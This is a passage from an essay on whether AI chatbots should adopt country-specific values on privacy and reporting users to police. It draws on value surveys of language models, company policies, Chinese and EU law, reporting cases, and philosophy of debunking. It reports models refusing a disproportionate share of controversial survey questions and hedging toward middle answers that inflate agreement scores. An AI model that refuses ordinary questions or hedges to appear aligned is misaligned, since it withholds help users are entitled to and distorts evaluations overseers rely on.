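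The shifts matched the values that speakers of each language report in the World Values Survey no more closely than chance would predict. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise found that asking in the local language changed models' answers without, on the whole, bringing them closer to local opinion. This also explains how language can have a clear effect here even though switching to Spanish made little difference to Atari's results, because the language changes the texts without bringing them closer to the values of its speakers.

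When the language of a question changes, models' answers may move towards official opinion. The Economist describes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put politically charged questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. Waight and colleagues attribute this to state-controlled media in the training data. On such topics, a chatbot that adapts to the user's language may express the views of a government that its citizens were not free to contradict.

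### Wording and forced choices

The wording of a request matters more than its language. The other 88 percent of the variation in the neutral texts was between texts by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic. This was still true when Amayuelas and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' output, so most of this variation comes from the prompts, which asked for different kinds of text (such as a news article or an editorial) and stressed different aspects of the topic. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of a model's general position.

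Some models' answers also vary when the wording stays the same. When Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, DeepSeek V4 departed from its most common answer about a quarter of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 5 percent of the time.

Most tests also force the model to choose an option. Wedgwood and colleagues told models to pick the closest option even when unsure. In ordinary use, a model may decline to choose. When The Economist asked whether schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Claude set out arguments on both sides without taking one. If Claude would also do this for a user, its default is neutrality, and a forced answer reveals a preference that users would rarely see.

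Refusals cause a related problem because they are not spread evenly. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21 percent of the prompts from Wightman and colleagues, who based their comparisons on the questions that every model answered. This excluded eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused most often in Arabic, so its results for Arab countries are based on fewer questions.

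A model can also score well without sharing anyone's values if it gives cautious answers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models that matched Europeans best, tended to choose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so at least part of the two models' advantage may come from hedging.

The World Values Survey has limits as a test of AI models. Wightman and colleagues point out that models have probably seen its questions and published results in training, so accurate predictions may partly reflect memorisation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adds that some of the questions capture people's lived experience more than their values. For example, the survey asks how safe people feel in their neighbourhood, which doesn't apply to a chatbot.

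### Survey answers and advice

What a model ticks on a survey may differ from what it tells a user with a problem. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use, because it scores the advice that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave on real-life dilemmas. It compares how individualist the advice was with how individualist people in each country are according to the World Values Survey. Adding the reported gap to each country's survey score gives the average score for the advice:

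| | People in the survey | Models' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.94 | 3.79 |
| India | 2.08 | 2.90 |
| Germany | 3.38 | 4.06 |
| Japan | 4.07 | 3.64 |

Higher scores indicate more individualist values. For Nigeria, India and Germany, the advice was more individualist than the population. For Japan, it was less individualist, which the paper attributes to an old stereotype of Japan as a group-oriented society. But the survey scores draw on attitudes to divorce, religion and authority, and the Japanese score high partly because few of them are religious, though secular people can still put family or colleagues first. Advice and survey answers may measure different things, in which case neither the gap for Japan nor the exact size of the gap for Nigeria means much.

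There is less evidence from real conversations. *One Model, Many Personalities*, a newsletter post by hilaryan, a specialist in multilingual products, reports that Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 of them and found that the values Claude expresses shift with the language. This fits the experiments on language. However, people may also bring different problems to a chatbot in different languages, and a model that discusses family disputes in one language and software in another will express different values even if its defaults are the same.

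### Questions about surveillance and security

None of these tests measures how a model would respond to the man who writes about his manager, or whether its response would depend on his country. Only Wedgwood and colleagues' question set clearly includes state surveillance, with three items on the subject, including the one about cameras in public places. The paper gives no separate results for these items, which count towards a broader scale of support for democracy on which models did poorly. Accepting surveillance counts as less democratic on that scale, although many people in democracies such as the UK accept cameras in public.

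There is slightly more evidence about security. Country prompting helped most on a group of questions that included whether freedom or security matters more and how much people worry about war and terrorism. So models may be able to predict roughly where people would put security first, but this doesn't show that they give different advice to people from those countries.

Haslett and colleagues left security out of their comparison of Chinese and American values because the survey has no Chinese answers to some of the security questions. Amayuelas and colleagues included crime prevention as a topic and asked for texts for and against "security measures". The neutral point varied more between languages than between models on all 14 topics, including crime. But "security measures" could mean anything from better street lighting to reading people's messages, and someone who wants the first may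 well object to the second.

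## Rules that developers and governments apply now

AI developers mostly apply one set of rules worldwide but let the language, tone, school curriculum and legally prohibited content vary by country. China's government goes much further by requiring AI services to uphold official values. When a user seems dangerous, whether to tell the police is mainly the company's decision. None of the policies below bases a default on a country's history, although OpenAI came close to doing so in Canada after a mass shooting.

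### What OpenAI lets countries change

*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) is OpenAI's policy on localisation, or adapting a model to a country. It is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want AI suited to their circumstances but can't develop a frontier model themselves.

| Feature | May it differ by country? |
|---|---|
| Language and tone | Yes |
| Curricula and teaching methods | Yes |
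| Content the law forbids | Yes, but ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why |
| Added content | Yes, but ChatGPT must identify the addition |
| Substance and balance of facts | No |
| Help with mass surveillance, persecution or terrorism | No |
| Manipulating people or weakening civic participation | No |

The last two rows apply to every use of OpenAI's models, including by governments. The promises about facts and disclosure cover only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. If a ministry built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the ban on mass surveillance would still apply, but the policy would not guarantee that citizens are told when content is missing.

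OpenAI separates obeying a law from adopting a value by having ChatGPT tell users when it omits something for legal reasons. If a country bans criticism of its king, for example, ChatGPT could leave out a critical passage there and tell the user that it did so for legal reasons. The user then knows that criticism of the king is missing because of the law and can look for it elsewhere. A model that had adopted the value would describe the king as beyond criticism, and the user would see no sign that anything was missing.

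The notice covers only what ChatGPT leaves out of its answers or adds to them, not who else reads the conversation. If a country required companies to report certain users to the police, the answers might not change.

The policy also leaves open how far values themselves may differ. It aims to reflect "cultural norms and values", but gives few examples of what that would involve beyond language, tone and legal requirements. It therefore doesn't settle the case of the user who suspects his neighbour of benefit fraud. ChatGPT could suggest talking to the neighbour first in one country and contacting the benefits office first in another without changing any facts. Whether that would change the balance of the facts is debatable, because advice about a neighbour is only partly a matter of fact.

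There is some evidence that OpenAI's models refuse requests from people who work for a state. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT would not help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But this person was an ordinary user, and a similar request from a partner government with a contract would be a harder test. OpenAI may face such a request, since the first group in its education programme includes Jordan, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates as well as Estonia, Greece and Slovakia.

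### The Estonian school pilot

The policy's main example of localisation is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students. OpenAI (2025) announced the partnership in February 2025 and promised all secondary school students and teachers access to ChatGPT Edu. Access was to begin with the 10th and 11th grades that September. By OpenAI's count, it reached more than 30,000 people in schools and public universities in its first year. In May 2026 the education minister said that about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using it, according to Fintech Baltic.

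In experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands, some pupils came to depend so much on a language model that they did worse without it than classmates who had never used one. Estonia wants to avoid this by changing how ChatGPT teaches. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonian scientists worked with OpenAI's scientists on the product, which is meant to support pupils' learning instead of doing the work for them. The University of Tartu and Stanford are studying the effects on 20,000 students over time.

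Estonian officials wanted to decide for themselves how schools use AI. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, a representative of AI Leap, the national programme, argues that the market and private companies would otherwise steer this. AI Leap works with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

ChatGPT's behaviour in the Estonian pilot is a national default, since it differs for Estonian pupils at their government's request. The default is based on an educational aim stated by a public body, not on Estonians' survey answers or their experience of Soviet rule, and researchers can check whether the product achieves that aim. The pilot therefore shows that national defaults are feasible for a limited purpose, but it provides little evidence on whether a company should treat Estonians' private conversations differently.

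### Anthropic, Google and a Swiss model

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has no national versions. Claude should, where feasible, act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and it should be wary of flattening the differences between them. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, much as a civil servant would. When the evidence is clear, it should still state plainly what it shows. This universal default is designed for people who disagree with each other, but Claude's survey answers suggest that its values are less neutral than intended.

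Businesses that deploy Claude can change its defaults within limits that Anthropic sets, and users can make further changes within limits that the business sets. For example, a user can ask for harsher feedback on an essay. Claude should weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, among other values, and a business can't order it to collect users' data illegally.

The constitution also applies to the man who writes about his manager. For now, Claude should basically rule out reporting people's misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could be serious, and that society has no established way of handling such reports. So Claude would not contact the police on its own initiative, though Anthropic's staff still might.

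Google's guidelines for its Gemini app come closer to deferring to the user. Within certain limits, Gemini should follow the user's instructions and not express any particular set of beliefs unless the user asks it to.

Switzerland has tried something closer to a national default. Public institutions there released an open model called Apertus in September 2025, and its developers wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" to guide its answers on controversial topics. The charter draws on Swiss political traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building, but most of its principles, such as accuracy, respect and preventing harm, would suit almost any country. This is consistent with the surveys of what people want from AI, in which national differences were mostly small.

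### What the law requires in China and the European Union

China's interim measures on generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. Anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values". The service must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The article that sets these rules also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, belief and other characteristics, a requirement that would be familiar in Europe. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

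In China, the government decides what the national values are and does not need to survey citizens. The law seems to affect what models say about politics much more than it affects their other values. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models still answer survey questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. A developer can evidently obey the law without producing a model that shares the values of most Chinese people.

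The measures also require a provider that discovers somebody using its service for illegal activity to act against the user, keep records and inform the authorities. This wouldn't necessarily cover the man in the example, who has described thoughts of revenge but no crime.

The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI but does not list values for a chatbot to express. The banned uses include social scoring and using only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. These bans have applied in every member state since February 2025. The Act leaves countries some choice over live facial recognition by police in public places. It bans the practice except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and each country decides whether to allow even those. Countries that value security differently can therefore set different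 rules within this common limit, but they have to do so by passing a law.

European data protection law restricts what a provider may do with conversations, but it doesn't prevent reports to the police. The General Data Protection Regulation recognises that a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime or threat in an individual case, unless it has a duty of secrecy. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to tell the authorities promptly if they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening somebody's life. A private conversation with a chatbot may not count as hosting.

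Germany's criminal code also requires anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder, while it can still be prevented, to warn the authorities or the intended victim. Those who fail to do so can go to prison. This duty might apply to an employee who read the man's messages, but only if the messages revealed an actual plan. A country with bitter memories of informers can still require people to report the most serious crimes.

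### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's threshold

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's account of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI closed the account instead. The attacker later opened a second one, which the company discovered only when the police released her name. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported.

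O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria several months earlier with the help of mental health and law enforcement experts. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can tell the police about a user even if the user has not mentioned the target, means or timing of an attack. The company would now report the account that it banned but did not report in 2025.

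The work on the criteria seems to have begun before the shooting, so Canadian opinion can't have been the original reason for it. Canadian politics did matter afterwards. The Logic reported that ministers threatened to change the law quickly unless OpenAI improved its procedures. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police and referrals to local helplines. She also promised to develop the criteria further in light of the shooting and "the Canadian context", but didn't explain what a Canadian threshold might look like.

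This is the closest any of these companies has come to basing a default on a country's experience. But the pressure came from ministers, two weeks after the attack, when public support for security measures may have been unusually high.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the procedure without mentioning Canada or any other country:

1. Automated systems look for signs of violence or other violations in conversations and users' behaviour.
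2. Trained staff read what the systems flag, together with the surrounding conversation, and can ban the user.
3. If there are signs of serious harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

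The basic test has changed very little, since Edelson quotes almost the same words from the earlier policy, but OpenAI now needs less evidence before it considers a risk imminent and credible. The man in the example has identified his manager and knows when she leaves the office, but he hasn't mentioned a weapon or a date. Those gaps might have prevented a report in June 2025, but they wouldn't now if the rest of the conversation suggested that he was serious. Staff could also conclude that he was venting, and two reviewers using the same criteria could disagree, as OpenAI's employees did about the Tumbler Ridge account.

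OpenAI has since added another possible response. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT might then end the man's conversation without anyone contacting the police.

### Florida and Strasbourg

The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, also predates the looser criteria. The suspect had used ChatGPT. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) groups the case with Tumbler Ridge and Strasbourg to illustrate what is at stake when companies decide whether to contact the police.

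A later Florida case shows the newer practice. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst began telling ChatGPT about a break-up and the places his former girlfriend often went. He soon threatened to kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May. An officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He had also been harassing the woman directly. He pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

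This case at first resembles the one with the manager, but the analyst went much further. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes his plan to wait in the car park of the woman's gym with flowers, and to shoot her and then himself if she refused to take him back. Few people would object to a report at that point. The case is a poor test of the change, because he had given a target, a place, a weapon and a deadline, and the stricter criteria would probably have led to the same decision.

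In Strasbourg, a 37-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the French domestic intelligence service. Particle News reports that the FBI detected the exchange and alerted the French authorities through Pharos, their portal for reporting illegal online content. A police tactical unit arrested him on 3 April 2026 but found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalised involuntarily after his release from custody.

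Anthropic has reported users too. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two cases about six weeks apart. In August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the San Francisco police four days later. He said he had been joking. The second user was the Florida woman who called Claude her diary. She wrote that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun.

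| Case | What the user wrote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in Florida, ChatGPT | Detailed plan to kill his former girlfriend | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| Man in Strasbourg, ChatGPT | Question about getting a gun to kill an agent | Case dropped, involuntary hospital stay |
| Man in San Francisco, Claude | Threat against Anthropic's chief executive | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
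| Woman in Florida, Claude | Threat against a sheriff's office | Felony charge |

The outcomes differ partly because the laws differ. In Florida, a threat typed to a chatbot led to a felony charge, while French prosecutors didn't consider questions to a chatbot enough to continue the case. The wording also differed, and asking about buying a gun is less clearly a threat than saying one will shoot people. Still, a company that uses one reporting threshold everywhere doesn't treat its users equally in every sense, because the same report can have quite different consequences for them depending on where they live.

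These are also the cases that made the news, so they don't show how often companies report harmless people or fail to report dangerous ones.

### Company judgement, national law and public opinion

Companies' own judgement currently matters most in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Huxiu explains that American law lets platforms disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard. Legislators designed these rules for email and messaging, and Christakis points out that companies now apply them to material that is harder to interpret and much more intimate. Information shared with a chatbot doesn't have the legal protection it would have if shared with a doctor during a consultation.

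AI companies' own reports to law enforcement may now be more common than requests from governments. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests, or about 87 per quarter in total, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the third quarter, it made over 200 reports to law enforcement on its own initiative, more than twice as many. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and one request may cover several accounts. But it suggests that a policy on government requests covers only a minority of the cases in which the authorities learn what somebody wrote.

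The published criteria don't vary by country, except for the promise to Canada. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI hasn't broken down its 200 reports by place or outcome, so outsiders can't tell whether staff judge a conversation from France as they would one from Florida. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, adds that the company gave no baseline for comparison, so we can't estimate how much the looser criteria increased the number of reports. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular report on the subject in early 2027. Anthropic has published even less. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's policies explain what the company may do, but not what threshold it uses or how quickly it acts.

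Public opinion seems to have influenced these decisions only indirectly. Most Canadians surveyed in March 2026 wanted some legal duty to report users. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a new regulator for social media and chatbots. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot services would have to publish safety plans and take "emergency measures in crisis situations". But the government's summary includes no duty to tell the police. BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* explains that one such measure is to let a user who may be about to kill someone "interact with a human being".

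Companies would also have to report their criteria for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). This would make their judgement more visible but would not replace it. The bill could still change, since a parliamentary committee was holding hearings on it in December 2026. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulation. Courts might also create a duty to report. OpenAI faces lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, and it is uncertain whether Canadian law already required it to contact the police.

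A company can also make the threshold irrelevant by designing its system so that it can't read conversations. In May 2026 Meta introduced a WhatsApp mode in which people talk to its AI inside hardware that Meta can't see into. Christakis welcomes the stronger confidentiality but notes that a provider who can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm. If the man wrote about his manager in that mode, Meta's staff couldn't review the conversation in any country, whatever people there thought about privacy or security.

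## Whether a value's historical origin gives it authority

Step 4 of the argument from history is that values have a claim to respect because of the events that produced them. Surveys and natural experiments can't test this step, because it is about what an AI company ought to do. A country's past can matter to that question as evidence about the effects of surveillance or terrorism, as a cause of present circumstances, and as the background to a decision that a people makes for itself. None of these gives a value authority merely because an event caused it.

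### History as evidence

A society that lived with informers learned from experience the harm informers do. If the lesson is sound, it also holds in countries that never had a secret police, just as a side effect that doctors discover in Germany is a reason to be careful with the drug in Brazil. History used as evidence in this way therefore supports caution everywhere, not a special rule for the countries that had informers.

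How much caution a country's history justifies depends on what people learned from it. Stasi informers passed ordinary opinions and private remarks to a state that punished people for them. This is strong evidence against letting a chatbot provider report political views, but much weaker evidence against letting it report a man who may be about to kill his former manager.

People who lived through terrorist attacks also learned a lesson that applies everywhere. A company that treats history as evidence has to weigh both lessons in one policy, rather than apply in each country only the lesson from that country's own past.

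A defender of national defaults might reply that people who lived through something understand it in a way that outsiders can't. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to listen to them carefully when deciding policy. But if former prisoners of the Stasi understand informing on others better than most people, their view should also influence what happens in countries where nobody has that experience.

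### History as circumstance

The same act can do more harm in one place than in another, so one principle can require different conduct. Let *p* be the probability that the man is planning an attack, *B* the good that a report to the police does if he is, and *H* the harm it does if he isn't. On average, a report does more good than harm if

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

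The numbers in this table are invented:

| Police | *B* | *H* | Report if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and respect suspects' rights | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Competent but mistreat suspects | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| Mistreat suspects and often fail to stop attacks | 50 | 25 | 33% |

A country belongs in the first row if its police behave decently now, however terrible its past, and in the second if they are abusive, even if the abuse began only last year. History is at most a clue to present conditions, which a provider can investigate directly.

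The formula leaves out the effect on other users. If news of such reports makes people afraid to tell a chatbot about violent thoughts, some may miss a chance to be talked out of acting on them. Every report then does extra harm *C*, whether or not the suspicion is correct, and the threshold becomes (*H* + *C*)/(*H* + *B*). With a *C* of 10, the threshold in the first row rises from 5 to 14 percent.

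A memory of the secret police could properly affect a default today by making people distrust the police for what they did 40 years ago. That distrust can make reports more harmful, even if the present police don't deserve it. But a provider would need evidence that people react this way, because living under a secret police doesn't reliably make people less tolerant of surveillance.

### History as self-determination

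A people may also be entitled to settle its own balance between liberty and security, whatever the cause of its views. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. A person can have one without the other, for instance when somebody forces a weak-willed person to do what that person really believes in.

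Enoch is writing about individuals, but the idea of sovereignty extends fairly naturally to countries. If a parliament forbids or requires providers to pass conversations to the police, voters don't have to prove that fear played no part in their views. Germany made this kind of decision when it imposed a duty to warn of a planned murder.

On this account, a value's authority comes from a people's decision to adopt it, and the history behind that decision adds none. So a company doesn't respect a people's self-determination by using their history to infer what they probably want. If a provider raised the threshold for reports in Germany because of the Stasi, the provider, not the Germans, would have made the decision.

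The analogy between persons and peoples is imperfect, because a majority of 60 percent also decides for the other 40 percent. This limitation is serious because most disagreement about surveillance is between people in the same country. It is one reason to require a procedure in which the minority can argue, vote and go to court before a majority view is treated as the country's own.

### The debunking argument

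Some philosophers argue that the origin of a value can count against it. Debunking arguments start from an explanation of why people believe something and conclude that they shouldn't be confident in it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, breaks them down into two premises and a conclusion. Applied to attitudes to surveillance, the argument goes:

1. People in a country hold their view of surveillance because of fear, or because they have got used to being watched.
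2. Fear and habituation are "off-track" processes, which means that they don't respond to whether a view is true.
3. So these people's view is unjustified.

A coin toss is the simplest case of an off-track process. Someone who learns that they settled a question by tossing a coin should stop being confident in the answer. But the answer may still be right, and Kahane stresses that debunking a belief never shows it to be false. Debunking also doesn't show that an AI system may ignore the people who hold the belief. That conclusion requires the further premise that only justified views should affect how the system behaves, which anyone who believes in self-determination will reject.

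**The causal premise** requires that the cause used to debunk a belief leave no room for a process that does track the truth. A cause unrelated to the belief's truth is not enough, because every belief has such causes. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician.

The effects of history on attitudes are usually too small for a national view's origin to discredit it. In an earlier example, an attack raised support for a surveillance measure from 50 to about 56 percent. If nobody moved the other way, only about one supporter in nine holds the view because of the attack, and the argument from origin doesn't apply to the other eight. The same arithmetic weakens the claim that history gives the national view authority, because most supporters would have held it anyway.

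**The epistemic premise** is doubtful when applied to fear, because fear can respond to real danger, as it did in London between the two attacks of July 2005. Fear goes wrong when it would be just as strong without the danger, or when it makes people support measures that do nothing to reduce the danger. Whether it has gone wrong has to be judged case by case.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) gives a broader version of the worry. Natural selection pushed human values towards whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and selection had nothing to do with them, then relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Street argues that thinking harder doesn't help, because we can only test our values against other values, which evolution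 also influenced.

Street argues that we can explain our moral beliefs more simply than by supposing that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. A tendency to help those who help you made our ancestors behave in ways that spread their genes, whether or not we really ought to return favours.

This reply works much less well for a secret police. Suppose a woman came to hate informing because an informer reported a friend's private remark and the friend went to prison. We can't explain her attitude without mentioning the harm the informer did, and that harm is also why informing was wrong, so what caused her view also largely justifies it. She can also check her view against values and facts that have nothing to do with the Stasi, whereas evolution, on Street's account, influenced nearly all of our values.

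### Adaptive preferences

Habituation is a better target for debunking than fear. In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we only count what the fox wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences that adjust to what is possible "adaptive preferences". Similarly, if people stopped expecting privacy because the state never gave them any, a company can't cite their indifference as a reason for reading their conversations.

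In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum discusses an example that the economist Amartya Sen drew from a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 percent described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5 percent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Nussbaum also met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had not considered their village unhealthy until a government programme taught them about hygiene. They then began to demand clean water.

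Yet adaptation is often harmless. As Nussbaum says, most children who dream of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player later settle for something else and are no worse off. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. Nussbaum proposes asking whether people have given up something they have a right to. This seems sensible, but the debunking argument can't establish how much privacy people are entitled to, and we need to know that before we can say whether their indifference is a problem.

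Elster offers a test that doesn't depend on such a judgement. Preferences that merely adapt to circumstances tend to reverse when the circumstances do, while preferences that come from learning tend not to. For example, people whose preferences merely adapt prefer the city while they live there, and the country once they move to it. Nussbaum applies this test to women who learn to read or gain political rights and don't wish to go back. Applying it to surveillance would mean following people who move from a heavily watched society to a freer one, to see whether they come to value their privacy and refuse to give it up.

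Enoch instead asks whether injustice shaped the preference. A woman in an oppressive society may prefer to go hungry so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. According to Enoch, that preference is not fully her own, even if she endorses it, because the society that produced it was violating her rights. But the injustice itself must help explain the preference. If kidnappers lock somebody in a room with a piano and the prisoner comes to love playing it, that love is genuine.

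In the case of a secret police, this test counts against a habit of obedience that people learned under a dictatorship, which seems right. But it also seems to count against a victim's wariness, because the state produced that wariness by wronging the victim. Enoch's solution is that people can make such a preference their own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it. Roland Brauckmann, who connected his unease about the NSA with his time in an East German prison, seems to have done roughly this. Others may have picked up a general suspicion, or a general obedience, without ever thinking about it.

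### Replies to the debunking argument

The standard reply is that debunking commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Kahane gives the example of a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease. Even if the theory were true, we would still have to look at Marx's arguments to find out whether he was right. Similarly, a German may have first opposed surveillance out of fear but now oppose it because of good arguments about the abuse of power.

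Treating a moving origin as support for a value is the same fallacy as treating a bad origin as a refutation. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that if an attitude has an evolutionary explanation, "this fact is neutral". Something similar seems true of historical explanations. If we learn that Germans value privacy because of the Stasi, we know where to look for their reasons, but we still have to ask whether those reasons are good.

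However, this reply works only when people have reasons that we can examine separately. Some disagreements about liberty and security come down to a bare intuition about their relative worth. Kahane argues that origins matter most when a belief rests on such an intuition, because nothing else supports the belief.

Experience can also improve judgement. A person who has lived under both a dictatorship and a democracy has more evidence for comparing them than someone who has lived under only one. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes reach a moral view because they recognise good reasons for it, an explanation that mentions only evolutionary, psychological and social causes will be incomplete. An explanation of correct mathematical beliefs that never mentioned mathematics would be incomplete in the same way.

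Another difficulty is that debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute, as Kahane notes. If fear of the police discredits one country's caution about surveillance, fear of bombs discredits another's support for it. The argument also applies to people who have experienced neither, because their relaxed attitude comes from where they happened to grow up. *Irrelevant Influences* describes how upbringing affects convictions about religion, morality and politics, although where somebody grew up has no bearing on which convictions are true. Upbringing also shaped the staff of an American AI company who write a universal default, so debunking can't be used to replace a country's values with the company's.

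It also assumes that there is a truth about how to balance liberty and security that people could get wrong. Kahane points out that debunking arguments make no sense without some objective standard of this kind. If the right balance for a country simply depended on its people's attitudes, fear or habit could distort only their beliefs about facts.

The most reasonable response to a value's doubtful origin may be modest. Yarandi (2023) discusses grey cases, in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is a cause for worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that people in such cases have a reason to do something that would address the worry. Someone worried about the origin of their attitude to surveillance, for example, could look at how often reports to the police prevent violence and how often they harm innocent people.

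### Three imagined countries

Three hypothetical countries have police who are equally competent and equally bound by law. In each, the man writes the same messages about his manager.

- The **wary country** had a secret police until 40 years ago. Because of it, 70 percent of people want providers to keep conversations from the police.
- The **tolerant country** had an equally brutal secret police. Its people think that anything a democracy does is mild by comparison, and 70 percent want providers to report threats.
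- The **frightened country** suffered a terrorist attack last month. Support for reporting threats has risen from 50 to 65 percent.

The wary country and the tolerant country have the same past and opposite attitudes. If a value got its authority from the event that caused it, the same event would justify both keeping the man's messages private and passing them on. (The tolerant country is only loosely realistic, since the "survival paradox" rests on a handful of interviews.)

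The two lessons are compatible when treated as evidence. The wary country's history shows that informers do terrible harm in a state that punishes opinions, and the tolerant country's history shows that surveillance does less harm under independent courts. Both statements are true in both countries, and together they support the same policy everywhere: reporting serious threats but never opinions.

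Circumstances could still justify a difference. Suppose the police in both countries fit the first row of the table above, but reports frighten other users into silence only in the wary country, where the threshold is therefore 14 percent instead of 5. If the staff think there is a 10 percent chance that the man is serious, they should report him in the tolerant country but not in the wary one. This is hard on the manager in the wary country, who faces the same danger with less protection. The provider could defend the difference only by showing that silence puts more people at risk, a factual claim it should check.

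A lack of complaints in the tolerant country also doesn't necessarily mean a lack of harm, since the widows near Calcutta complained little despite being harmed. The provider could tell people how many innocent users it had reported and what happened to them, and then ask again. If they still favoured reporting, it would be difficult to dismiss their tolerance as mere adaptation, because they would have endorsed reporting knowing its effects, as Enoch's account requires.

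The attack is evidence that attacks happen, which people outside the frightened country already knew. It might also change the circumstances. If the attackers have accomplices who are still free, for example, a message about explosives is more likely to be serious than it was two months ago, and the staff should take that into account. But the bombing is hardly evidence about a man who resents his former manager, and the new public mood gives the provider almost no reason to treat him differently.

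Self-determination allows each of the three countries to pass a law on reporting, and a provider that operates there would normally have to follow it, within the limits that human rights set. The frightened country has the same right as the others, but it is deciding at a bad time, because support for security measures often fades within weeks or months. A law that expires after two years unless parliament renews it would respect the decision and allow for the likelihood that people will change their minds. Without a law, the 65 percent is only a poll result, and it may soon fall by 15 points.

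### Whether durability adds authority

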